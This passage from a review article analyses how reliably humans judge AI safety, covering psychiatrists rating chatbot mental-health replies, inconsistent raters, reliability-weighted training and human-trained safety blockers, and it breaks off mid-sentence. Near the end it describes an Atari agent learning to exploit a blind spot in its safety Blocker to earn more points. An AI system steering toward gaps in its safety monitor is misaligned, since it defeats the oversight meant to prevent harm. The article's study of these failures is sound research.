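The researchers also calculated *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On boundaries it was −0.203, which they took to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. But a difference in strictness can produce a negative alpha by itself. If one rater gives ten replies a 4 and another gives all ten a 2, their scores for the same reply always differ, while two scores drawn at random from the twenty differ only about half the time. Alpha is then −0.9, although the raters never ranked any two replies in opposite orders. The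 ICC on boundaries was slightly above zero, which means that the psychiatrists' scores did rise and fall together a little, and that they differed mainly in how strictly they scored.

### Suicide, self-harm and hallucinations

The researchers measured how much the psychiatrists disagreed about the replies by calculating the average distance of the three scores from their mean. Scores of 5, 4 and 3, for example, have an average distance of 0.67. The average distance was 0.598 for replies to users with suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm, and 0.461 for ADHD, the lowest of the ten risks.

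Jafari and colleagues write that experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, but their table shows slightly more disagreement, at 0.602, about replies that might reinforce hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant when tested on its own, with a p-value of about 0.02. The evidence is weaker if the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the ranking, because they could have compared 45 pairs among the ten risks.

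The individual replies support the finding better. Seven of the ten replies that the psychiatrists disagreed about most were about suicide or self-harm, although only a fifth of all replies were about these two risks. The researchers suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different amounts of risk and disagree about how firmly a chatbot should direct someone in crisis.

Disagreement also depended on which model wrote the reply. On boundaries, the average distance was highest for GPT-5, at 0.921, followed by Grok-4, at 0.758. An agreement rate measured on one chatbot's replies may therefore not hold for another's.

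### What the psychiatrists said

Rater A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone and gave the highest scores overall. Rater B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a safe but cold reply might make the person close the chat and never try again. Rater C looked for attention to the user's culture and circumstances, and said a reply suited to one community could be completely wrong for another.

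The raters' explanations closely match their boundaries scores. Rater C gave a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and was surprised by how few replies did. Rater A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

Rater C gave the highest harm scores, and a 5 on the study's scale means no foreseeable harm, so Rater C saw the least harm of the three raters. The paper interprets these scores the other way and describes Rater C as seeing more harm than the others did. It also describes Rater C as generally strict, but Rater C considered the replies almost harmless, though weak on empathy and boundaries.

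The psychiatrists also pointed to problems that affect any rating of a single reply. Reassurance may comfort a person today but delay treatment for years. Rater B had to imagine who would receive each reply and knew that a colleague might imagine someone else. Rater B also noted that there is no objective test for a good response.

### How many raters an average needs

The usual answer to disagreement is to average more raters. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of $k$ raters from the reliability $r$ of one:

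$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

For boundaries, $r$ is 0.087. With three raters the formula gives 0.222, which matches the 0.223 in the table apart from rounding. To reach 0.7, a common minimum, the number of raters must be at least

$$k = \frac{0.7 \times (1-0.087)}{0.087 \times (1-0.7)} \approx 24.5$$

so a project would need 25 psychiatrists. Rating all 360 replies on this one factor would then take 9,000 ratings, more than the whole study collected. Active listening, the factor with the highest agreement, would need six psychiatrists.

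The figure of 25 is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for $r$ runs from 0.051 to 0.123, which corresponds to a range from 44 down to 17 psychiatrists. The formula assumes that new psychiatrists would differ from one another about as much as these three did.

### What the average describes

Jafari and colleagues object that an average may match nobody's judgement. If 13 of the 25 psychiatrists share Rater A's standard and give a reply a 4 for boundaries, while 12 share Rater C's and give it a 2, the average is about 3. In the study's instructions, a 3 describes a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive, which is not how any of the 25 saw it. A second panel might well arrive at the same 3, but that wouldn't make it a correct description. The researchers regard averaging as a policy choice because it settles which mistakes the chatbot makes and who bears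 the risk.

Average ratings can still rank replies sensibly. A reply that reminds the user it is an AI and also recommends professional help would score well with both groups, so its average would be higher than that of the reply they disagreed about. A reward model trained on the averages would favour the reminder, though less strongly than Rater C would want. Averaging is a bigger problem when some raters object to a change that others consider an improvement, for example if some think repeated reminders drive away a person in crisis. The study did not train a reward model or classifier on the ratings, so it doesn't show how much the disagreement would change a chatbot.

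Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, tested averaging with 14 simulated judges, language models instructed to rate like a child, a professor, a chief executive and so on. A model that predicted the judges' scores explained 57.5% of the variation when each answer had a score from one randomly chosen judge, and 69.5% when it had the average of all 14. Averaging made the scores easier to predict, but not necessarily better. When the researchers distorted some judges' scores, consistent bias and avoidance of the ends of the scale did more damage than random errors. Rater C's scores for boundaries, nearly all of them a 2, resemble the more damaging kind of distortion.

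Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start, and keeping their scores separate instead of averaging them. They also suggest treating disagreement as a warning, so that a chatbot behaves more cautiously or hands over to a person in situations where experts disagree.

### Noise, wording or professional approach

The disagreement has three possible explanations. The psychiatrists may have scored inconsistently, they may have read the instructions differently, or they may have held different professional views about what a chatbot should do. Further tests could separate these explanations:

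| Explanation | If the same psychiatrist rates the replies again | If the questions are more precise | If several psychiatrists of each approach take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Scores change about as much as they differ between colleagues | Little changes | Those who share an approach agree no more than others |
| Unclear instructions | Scores mostly repeat | Most of the disagreement disappears | Those who share an approach agree no more than others |
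| Different professional views | Scores mostly repeat | Psychiatrists still disagree about how much a fault should count | Those who share an approach agree more |

Random error alone cannot explain the psychiatrists' disagreement. Rater A gave a higher score than Rater C in 52% of comparisons and a lower score in only 15%, whereas random errors would have made the two equally common. But each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so the study cannot show how much random error there was in addition to the consistent differences between raters.

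The instructions for boundaries were probably part of the problem. Level 2 combined two faults, lacking a disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. Level 4 required a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. A reply with no disclaimer that avoids diagnosis and recommends a doctor fits half of each level. Rater C tended to give 2s and Rater A tended to give 4s, and in the interviews they described disagreeing about this kind of reply. Separate yes-or-no questions about the disclaimer and diagnosis would have let them agree on the facts.

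Jafari and colleagues favour the third explanation. They argue that more training would have pushed the psychiatrists to conform, and that any attempt to reconcile the scores would force somebody to give up a reasonable clinical view. The interviews support them on boundaries, since Rater A and Rater C held different standards and could explain them. However, the psychiatrists gave their reasons after they had finished rating, when people can come up with a principle to fit what they did. The study also had only one psychiatrist per approach, so it cannot separate the approach from the person. The researchers claim that better measurement would not resolve the disagreement, but they tried only one set of instructions and acknowledge that further calibration might help.

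### Whether clearer criteria help

Clinicians agreed much more closely in a study of suicide risk that used more detailed criteria. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users played by language models. Three clinicians judged each conversation on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human care. They filled in a form with 30 defined items, and their answers determined whether each dimension was rated best practice, suboptimal, potentially very harmful or not relevant. Agreement across all dimensions together, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77.

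The developers and the outside experts they consulted had already decided the question that divided Rater A and Rater C, which was how serious it is when a chatbot fails to remind the user that it is an AI. The criteria on the form classed this as suboptimal with low potential for harm, so the clinicians only had to notice whether the reminder was there. Their agreement shows that people can apply such a rule consistently, but not that they would have chosen it.

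Agreement was already 0.81 on the first 30 conversations, before the clinicians received any feedback on their ratings, so the initial training and the form probably mattered more than the later corrections. *VERA-MH* (2026), the developers' description of the test that uses the form, also attributes part of the agreement between clinicians and language models acting as judges to the form's narrower questions.

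The comparison with the psychiatrists is only suggestive, because the two studies used different conversations, scales and ways of calculating agreement. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared workplace culture may have raised the agreement. Even so, the three clinicians were unanimous in only 75% of their judgements. The most common disagreement was between ratings of best practice and potentially very harmful, partly because a single item on the form could move a reply from one to the other.

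Physicians still disagree when they judge chatbot answers against yes-or-no criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's medical answer met a written criterion. Most answers had two verdicts per criterion, and the physicians were split in 22.5% of cases. They said yes 77% of the time, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is roughly 0.36.

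The physicians disagreed in a different way from the psychiatrists. Only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts came from some physicians being more lenient than others, and almost 82% came from neither the physician nor the criterion. With simple criteria and many raters, no physician stood out as Rater C did, but two physicians could still judge the same answer differently. No physician judged the same case twice, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement came from individual physicians being inconsistent.

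Physicians were split in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% of cases where the medical question had no settled answer and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. This fits Rater B's remark that each psychiatrist has to imagine the person asking. A developer could therefore reduce some disagreement by giving raters more background on the user, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

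### How far three psychiatrists generalise

Jafari and colleagues present their study as proof that experienced psychiatrists can disagree this much. Three raters are enough to show that, but too few to estimate how much psychiatrists in general disagree. The ICC on boundaries depends heavily on Rater C and could have been much higher with a different third psychiatrist. By the usual formula, with only three raters, the true variance in strictness could be anywhere from a quarter of the estimate to many times larger.

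How each study chose its raters also affects the result. Jafari and colleagues looked for psychiatrists with different approaches, so they may have found more disagreement than a random sample would show. Bentley and colleagues used coworkers from one company and may have found less. The psychiatrists had all trained in the United States, where a disclaimer may matter more or less than in other countries.

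Patients, carers and crisis-line volunteers might judge the safety of replies differently. Jafari and colleagues expect that including them would increase the disagreement, but they did not test this. A chatbot that keeps referring someone to a therapist could be the less safe choice if that person has no access to one, and a panel of only psychiatrists may not notice this.

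## Raters who contradict their own safety scores

The psychiatrists scored each chatbot reply only once, so it is unknown how many of their scores would have changed on another day. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such changes in two large existing sets of ratings by finding people who had happened to score nearly the same thing twice. They argue that some ratings express no opinion, and that a reward model trained on them learns noise.

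### Searching for accidental repeats

PRISM and PluriHarms both use a 100-point scale. In PRISM, people scored how much they liked a chatbot's replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were, so only PluriHarms measures judgements of safety directly.

The researchers used a small language model to turn each request into a list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings get similar lists. A similarity of 1 means that the lists match. The researchers paired requests that the same person had rated if their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same request twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9%), and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 were (35.7%).

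The 19.9% figure for PRISM is doubtful. In the paper's later check with the same cutoff, 54.9% of 43,933 similar pairs were inconsistent. The typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, which fits the later figure better.

Neither rate measures how often people contradict themselves, because the search compared only the requests, not the replies. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical requests, but only 65 also had identical replies. In the other 71, the person had scored two different replies, and raters are supposed to give better replies better scores.

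In 44 pairs, the request, the reply and the model that wrote it were all identical. The two scores differed by 35 points on average, and one person scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. These pairs are much stronger evidence that people contradict themselves, but they don't show how often, because the analysis left out exact repeats with similar scores. Some of the gaps may also have a good reason. One person thanked the chatbot for its investing advice and scored its polite answer 100 once and 50 another time, perhaps because the scores reflected the earlier advice.

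### Four kinds of inconsistency

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into four categories, based on what the person was rating:

| Category | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no opinion and gives a number because the task requires one | 25 | The greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms an opinion on the spot, based on whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
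| Measurement artefact | The person misunderstood the task or wasn't paying attention | 4 | A reply that only repeated the question, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The person cares about the question but hasn't made up their mind | 1 | A reply that agreed with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse. He found that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related.

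The categories matter because they call for different remedies. A project could discard non-attitudes, ask clearer questions where people construct their preferences, and keep genuine preferences. But the researchers could not observe what the raters were thinking, so they classified a case as a non-attitude if they could not imagine a reasonable preference about its content. They found that all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar content were non-attitudes, and took this as support for the categories. This result was largely built in, because they had classified the cases partly by type of content.

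Inattention could explain more than the four cases attributed to it. Four of the paper's nine PRISM examples include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale, which a bored rater might choose or leave unchanged.

### When a gap is justified

The PluriHarms result rests on seven pairs of requests. One researcher decided that three of the pairs asked for the same thing in different words. In the other four, one request was more harmful, for example because it asked for more personal details about pupils at a school. The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper:

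| Pairs of requests | What the rater did | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Same request in different words | Scores within 15 points | 199 |
| | Scores 16 to 30 points apart | 35 |
| | Scores more than 30 points apart | 47 |
| One request more harmful | More harmful request scored over 15 points higher | 106 |
| | Scores within 15 points | 255 |
| | More harmful request scored over 15 points lower | 31 |

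The headline count of 240 inconsistent pairs includes 106 in which the rater gave the more harmful request a clearly higher score, as the researchers expected, so at least 44% of the "inconsistencies" were sensible distinctions. The researchers' stricter count of 78 pairs, or 11.6%, includes only equivalent requests scored more than 30 points apart and pairs in which the less harmful request scored more than 15 points higher.

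Random variation in a person's scoring can also produce a gap of 15 points. If a person's scores varied around a settled view with a standard deviation of 10 points, two scores for the same request would differ by at least 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points only 3% of the time. For the equivalent requests, 29% of the gaps were over 15 points, but 17% were over 30. Random variation of this size could therefore explain how many gaps passed the 15-point cutoff, but not how many were over 30 points.

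Some of the large gaps may come from real differences between the requests. Two requests asked how to run a nuclear reactor dangerously, and one person scored them 100 and 0. The first asked how to override safety systems while ignoring alarms, and the second asked for a plan to get the most power out of the reactor. The whole group also scored the first higher on average, 79.6 against 64.7, so many people apparently saw a difference where the researcher did not.

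The two requests about finding weaknesses in an app are better evidence of instability. Their average scores were almost the same, 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22% of the raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Some raters must have found the first request much worse and others the second, so neither wording was generally more alarming. Averaging many raters' scores hides these differences, but a reward model trained on one score per request would learn from them.

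### What inconsistency does to the average

To see whether inconsistent raters change the overall result, the researchers used a different measure. They grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio near 1 means a person's scores vary as much within a theme as they do overall. Most people's ratios were below 1.

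The half of the raters with the lower ratios rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive, so averaging everyone's scores makes dangerous requests look safer. They also found almost no connection between the ratio and people's age, politics, education or the other traits they tested, so a project could not screen for inconsistent raters in advance.

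However, the ratio measures how widely a person's scores are spread, not whether they contradict each other. Suppose five requests about privacy range from where a chief executive went to university to how to find a stranger's home address. One rater scores them 85, 90, 90, 95 and 90, and another scores them 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95. The second rater may well have the higher ratio, even though their scores distinguish better between the requests. The link with permissiveness could arise in the same way, because a rater who scores nearly every request on a sensitive theme close to 100 has both a high average and a small spread.

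The researchers also simulated a small project by drawing five raters at random for each request and calling the request harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from low-ratio raters changed the verdict for 17 requests, and drawing only from high-ratio raters changed it for 11. The paper's headline claim is that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the verdict for 18.6% of requests. The two counts add up to 28, which is 18.6% of about 150 requests. If the figure came from this sum, filtering out the high-ratio raters changed only 17 verdicts, or about 11%.

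None of this shows that the new verdicts were better. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency improves a reward model.

### A real repeat test

A proper test would show the same people the same items again, with the same surrounding conversation and without telling them, and count all the repeats, including those with matching scores. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. For a project with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. For important datasets, they suggest having the same people rate 20% to 30% of the items again after one or two weeks.

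They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person. This is enough to spot someone who answers at random, but not to rank careful raters. If a person gives consistent scores on 16 of 20 repeats, the 95% confidence interval for their true consistency rate is about 58% to 92%.

Ghafouri and colleagues did not run a repeat test, and the studies of psychiatrists and physicians described earlier did not include one. Repeat tests exist for other judgements, such as answers to Converse's political questions and readings of the bone-density X-rays that McHugh discusses, but they don't show how consistently people score safety.

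A repeat test also doesn't detect raters who consistently misunderstand the question. For example, a rater who takes "harmful" to mean "offensive" may give the same scores every time.

### Whether scores rise with severity

Researchers can also check a rater's scores against other people's judgements to see whether the rater gives worse items higher scores. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) introduces two measures for this and applies them to AI-generated images that people had scored from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). The raters came from 30 groups defined by ethnicity, age and gender, and each group's score for an image was the one most of its members chose. Five trained experts also marked each image safe or unsafe according to written guidelines.

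The first measure, *monotonic precision area*, starts from the share of images at each score that the experts marked unsafe. This share should rise with the score. The table shows three invented raters:

| Rater | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 10% | 20% | 40% | 70% | 90% | 0.70 |
| Flat in the middle | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% | 0.53 |
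| Dips in the middle | 10% | 60% | 40% | 50% | 90% | 0.42 |

The measure compares the share of unsafe images at each score with the highest share reached up to each lower score. It adds the rises, subtracts the drops, and divides the total by 6, the largest possible value on this scale. The measure is meant to reward fine distinctions, but the best result goes to a rater who uses the scale like a yes-or-no question. A rater whose images are all safe at scores 0 and 1 and all unsafe at 2 to 4 gets a perfect 1, while one whose share of unsafe images rises from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points gets only 0.83.

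The second measure, *weighted recall area*, is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe image received a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one.

Compared with the experts, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest results on the first measure, meaning that a higher score from them was a less reliable sign that the experts would object. On the second, they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups. When Mishra and colleagues instead compared each group with all the other crowd raters, the Black groups had the lowest results on both measures. The researchers suggest that a crowd's collective judgement may miss harms that historically marginalised groups notice, while the experts' guidelines may cover them.

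A group's result therefore depends on whose judgement counts as correct. It also depends on how much its members agree, since the most common score is less stable when they disagree. Among the ethnic groups, East Asian raters agreed with one another the least.

In a second dataset of 107,620 online comments, the groups for whom religion was important and the LGBTQ+ groups scored lower on the first measure than the other raters. People aged 18 to 24 scored highest on both measures combined, possibly because they were most familiar with the slang. Mishra and colleagues warn against using the measures to exclude groups, but they recommend selecting the most responsive raters from every group. This would favour the members who agree most with the chosen standard.

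### Weighting raters by reliability

Training methods can also give some raters more influence than others. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, propose a method called RGPO. It works with data in which several people compare the same two chatbot replies, A and B:

1. Each rater's answer becomes a vote for A, for B or for a tie.
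2. The algorithm estimates which answer is probably correct for each pair, giving more influence to raters it considers reliable.
3. It estimates each rater's reliability again from how often their votes match these answers. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.
4. It labels each pair with the most probable answer and discards the ties.
5. It gives each remaining pair a weight, which is higher when reliable raters agree, and trains the chatbot on the weighted pairs.

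In step 2, a reliable rater can outvote two others. Suppose two raters who are right 60% of the time choose A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand and ties are ignored, the probability that B is correct is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.1} = 0.8$$

For step 5, the algorithm adds up the reliability of the raters on each side and calculates the *entropy* $H$ of the split, which is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the sides are equal. The weight is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(1-H)+1)$ at the setting used in the main experiments. For four raters, it gives:

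| Votes | Reliability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | Any | 0.88 |
| 3 to 1 | All equal | 0.59 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.7 for the three, 0.4 for the dissenter | 0.68 |
| 2 to 2 | All equal | 0.50 |

An evenly split pair, if the algorithm keeps it, still counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on two language models, two datasets and three training methods, using automatic benchmarks that compare a chatbot's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. RGPO improved 32 of 36 results, and 15 of those improvements were statistically significant. Ten of the 15 came from SimPO, a training method that performed very badly on one of the datasets without RGPO. With a more common method, RGPO raised a small Llama model's win rate on one benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6%.

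Most of the gain came from estimating the labels, not from the weights. On that benchmark, the model reached 43.7% with neither the reliability estimates nor the weights, 45.4% with only the estimates, and 42.5% with only the weights. The estimates also increased the share of pairs labelled as ties, which were discarded. This share rose from 12% with ordinary voting to 29% in the dataset behind these figures, and from 12% to 32% in the other dataset. Part of the benefit probably came from leaving out contested pairs.

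The reliability estimates have weaknesses. Most of the raters with very low reliability had labelled only a few pairs, so the method had little evidence about them. The second dataset did not identify its raters, so the researchers treated the first rating listed for every pair as one person's, the second as another's, and so on.

### A consistent minority

RGPO measures a rater's reliability by agreement with labels inferred from all the raters, not by the rater's consistency with their own judgments. Suppose eight of ten raters share one standard of what is acceptable and two share a stricter one. All ten apply their standard perfectly, and the two standards give the same answer for 60% of the pairs. The algorithm will usually settle on the majority's answers, so the eight get a reliability of 1.0 and the two strict raters get 0.6. If two raters from each group judge a pair on which the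 standards differ, an ordinary vote is a tie, but RGPO chooses the majority's answer because it has assigned the strict raters a lower reliability.

A rater who shares the majority's standard but gets 40% of the pairs wrong through carelessness would also score 0.6. The algorithm records what kinds of mistakes each rater makes, but the reliability score reflects only how often they are right.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO only on judgements of helpfulness. Losing the minority's view could be more serious for safety. If the strict raters recognise a coded threat or a sign of suicidal intent that the others overlook, RGPO would treat their objections as errors. In the image study, a method of this kind would probably give less weight to Black raters, whose scores agreed least with those of the other raters. Discarding contested pairs would also remove many of the replies about suicide and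 self-harm that divided the psychiatrists.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose weighting raters by their consistency with themselves, which would protect the strict raters. The two kinds of weighting treat four types of rater differently:

| Rater | Weight by self-consistency | Weight by agreement with others |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, shares the majority's standard | High | High |
| Steady, applies a different standard | High | Low |
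| Careless or undecided | Low | Low |
| Gives everything the same score | High | Low |

Even with both weights, a project cannot distinguish a rater who consistently disagrees with the majority from one who gives everything the same score. It could separate them by checking whether each rater's scores vary, then asking those who disagree with the majority to explain a few of their scores.

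## What the studies share and how far their numbers reach

The eight main studies collected judgements in different ways and for different purposes, so it helps to set them side by side.

| Study | Form of judgement | Who judged, and how many | Did the judgements train an agent? | Who defined "unsafe" | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Blocking actions in Atari games | Two of the researchers | Yes | The researchers | No catastrophes in two games; a fiftieth of the deaths in a third |
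| Rahtz and colleagues | Reward curves for imagined clips | One contractor per round | Yes | The researchers | 3 to 20 times fewer falls in training than with trial and error |
| Poletti and colleagues | Stopping a run | A program; 100 volunteers in a survey | The program's did, the volunteers' did not | The researchers, who placed the hazards | Volunteers' typical stopping times came near the formula's in three of four videos |
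| Chirra and colleagues | Safe or unsafe label per segment | A program | Yes | The simulator's cost function | At least about 80% of the reward reached with the true cost in 7 of 11 robot tasks |
| Gong and colleagues | Preference plus safety labels | A program in 38 tasks; an unstated number of people in two driving tasks | Yes | A cost limit in the 38 tasks; the judges in the driving tasks | People judged 85% of drives safe, against 77% without safety labels |
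| Kazantzidis and colleagues | Safety verdicts, then a preference | One person; a second repeated the work | Yes | The researchers, apart from borderline cases | No time off the road in test drives, at about a sixth less distance |
| Jafari and colleagues | Scores on eight scales | Three psychiatrists | No | Written scales, which the psychiatrists read differently | ICC for a single rater between 0.09 and 0.30 |
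| Ghafouri and colleagues | Scores on a 100-point scale, reanalysed | 100 people in one dataset, and the raters of another | No | Each rater | 11.6% of near-repeats inconsistent on the strict count |

### Fixed rules and untested judges

In most of the studies that trained agents, the judges applied a rule that somebody had already settled. If the researchers know which states are unsafe, they can count an agent's violations without asking anybody, and so check whether the agent learned what the judges meant. But a settled rule leaves the judges little to disagree about. A contractor told to draw the curve below zero near the edge can be careless or misjudge a distance, but does not decide whether the edge is dangerous.

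The driving test of PreSa is the clearest exception, because the judges there decided for themselves which drives were safe, but the study reports no measure of agreement. In the DROPJ study, two people judged the same pairs of clips and rarely disagreed about safety, but the researchers' instructions had already given them the right answer for most situations.

The two studies of consistency have the opposite gap. The psychiatrists and the raters of chatbot requests could apply their own standards, and their scores varied a great deal, but neither study trained an agent on those scores.

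A single experiment could cover both. Researchers would ask several people to judge the same clips by their own standards, measure how much the judges agree, and train a separate agent on each person's answers. Comparing the agents would show how much the disagreement affects behaviour. DROPJ did a small version of this with two people. At 66 minutes of judging per person, ten people would need 11 hours, much less than the 160 hours contractors spent exploring the 3D arena.

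### What a count of zero proves

The Blocker let through no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. How much this proves depends on how many dangers it faced.

Suppose a classifier misses a share $p$ of all dangers, and each danger is an independent test. The chance that it catches $n$ dangers in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the miss rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

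$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a classifier catches all of 120 dangers held back from its training, the upper bound on its miss rate is 3/120, or 2.5%. A classifier that misses one danger in 40 could still pass this test by luck.

| Dangers tested, none missed | Highest miss rate the test leaves open |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
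| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One miss among the 120 would raise the bound to just under 4%.

The 120 labelled catastrophes in Pong were used to train the Blocker, so they cannot also test it, because a network can fit its training examples and fail on new ones. If the researchers had held back 30 of the 120 and the Blocker had caught all 30, a miss rate of 9.5% would still have been plausible.

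The long run afterwards, in which the Blocker supervised alone, is better evidence. Here $n$ counts only the dangerous actions that the agent proposed, not the millions of harmless frames. The agent took about 200,000 frames to learn to avoid the forbidden zone. If it kept proposing a dangerous action once every 166 frames until then, the Blocker faced perhaps 1,000 of them, which puts the bound at about 0.3%. Saunders and colleagues measured about one attempt per 100,000 frames in the trained agent, so another ten million frames would add only about 100 to $n$.

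A bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 dangers. At the judge's speed in Pong, 0.8 seconds per observation, a person would need about 111 hours to collect them from a beginner agent that errs constantly. Collecting them from an agent that errs once in 100,000 observations would take more than seven years of nonstop watching.

The bound also assumes that later dangers resemble the tested ones, and this assumption failed in Road Runner. The agent there could score more by losing a life at the right moment, because it then repeated part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and for 16 million frames deaths stayed rare apart from a few spikes. Then the agent learned to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The Blocker did not recognise the danger in that position, and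 the agent kept returning to it because doing so earned more points. A bound calculated from the first 15 million frames would have been badly wrong from then on. When an agent gains from the Blocker's misses, learning tends to lead it towards them, so the dangers it meets are not a random sample.

### Many labels from few people

Studies often report the number of labels, which can be large when the number of judges is small. Labels from the same person resemble one another, because a strict judge is strict about every clip. If $k$ judges each label $m$ different clips, and the correlation among one judge's labels is $r_{\text{judge}}$, the labels carry about as much information as

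$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k \times m}{1 + (m-1)\,r_{\text{judge}}}$$

independent labels, each from a different person. For three judges with 500 labels each and a correlation of 0.1, this gives

$$\frac{1{,}500}{1 + 499 \times 0.1} = \frac{1{,}500}{50.9} \approx 29.5$$

If judges reject 20% of clips on average, even a correlation of 0.1 means that their individual rejection rates have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, so rates of 7% and 33% would both be ordinary.

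| Judges | Labels each | Total labels | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 28 |
| 3 | 500 | 1,500 | 29 |
| 30 | 50 | 1,500 | 254 |
| 150 | 10 | 1,500 | 789 |

If labels from the same judge have a correlation of 0.1, three judges can never provide an effective sample size above $3/0.1 = 30$, however many clips they label. Going from 100 to 500 labels per judge therefore adds almost nothing. Spreading the same 1,500 labels over 30 people makes the effective sample size more than eight times as large.

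This calculation applies when the question is what people in general would reject. With 29 effective labels and a rejection rate of 20%, the 95% interval is about 14 points either way, compared with 2 points for 1,500 independent labels. The 14-point figure is optimistic because it assumes the correlation is known. If researchers have to estimate the spread between judges from the three judges, the interval typically widens to more than 30 points either way. If the question is instead whether a network has learned one particular judge's standard, all 500 of that judge's labels count.

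The three psychiatrists gave 1,080 scores for boundaries on a scale from 1 to 5. Their means were 3.82, 3.54 and 2.13, and the overall mean was 3.16. If the scores are treated as independent, the margin of error on the overall mean is about a tenth of a point. If the three psychiatrists are instead treated as a random sample of psychiatrists, the calculation uses only their three means, and the 95% interval for the average psychiatrist is 3.16 ± 2.25, which is wider than the scale.

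Jafari and colleagues call their overall ICC of 0.269 stable because its confidence interval is narrow, from 0.245 to 0.293. The interval is narrow because it is based on 2,880 combinations of reply and factor, but the same three psychiatrists rated all of them. Three other psychiatrists could easily produce an ICC outside that interval.

The survey on stopping an agent, by contrast, is stronger in its number of participants. Its 100 volunteers made nine decisions each, and with the same correlation of 0.1 their 900 answers would be equivalent to 500 independent ones. However, the survey covers only nine situations, because everybody watched the same nine videos.

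### Two correlations with one name

Statisticians also call $r_{\text{judge}}$ an intraclass correlation, so it can be confused with the ICC that measures agreement. Suppose that ratings have a total variance of 10, of which 4 comes from real differences between clips, 1 from differences in strictness between judges, and 5 from everything else.

| | What it compares | In this example | Which value researchers want |
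|---|---|---|---|
| ICC for agreement | Two judges' ratings of the same clip | 4/10 = 0.4 | High |
| Correlation within a judge | One judge's ratings of two different clips | 1/10 = 0.1 | Low |

Agreement between judges and correlation within a judge can both be low if most of the variation is noise. The Spearman-Brown formula uses the ICC for agreement to give the number of judges needed for a dependable average score on each clip. The formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$ uses the correlation within a judge to give the effective sample size of a set of labels from a few people.

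### Seeds and people

Researchers who train agents usually repeat the training with several random seeds and show the spread of the results as error bars. Rahtz and colleagues plotted the middle half of 15 runs, but all 15 used the same contractors' sketches, so the error bars don't show how much the results would vary with different contractors.

Suppose that the choice of judge changes an agent's accident rate with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the seed changes it with a standard deviation of 3. With $J$ judges and $S$ seeds for each, the average result has a standard error of

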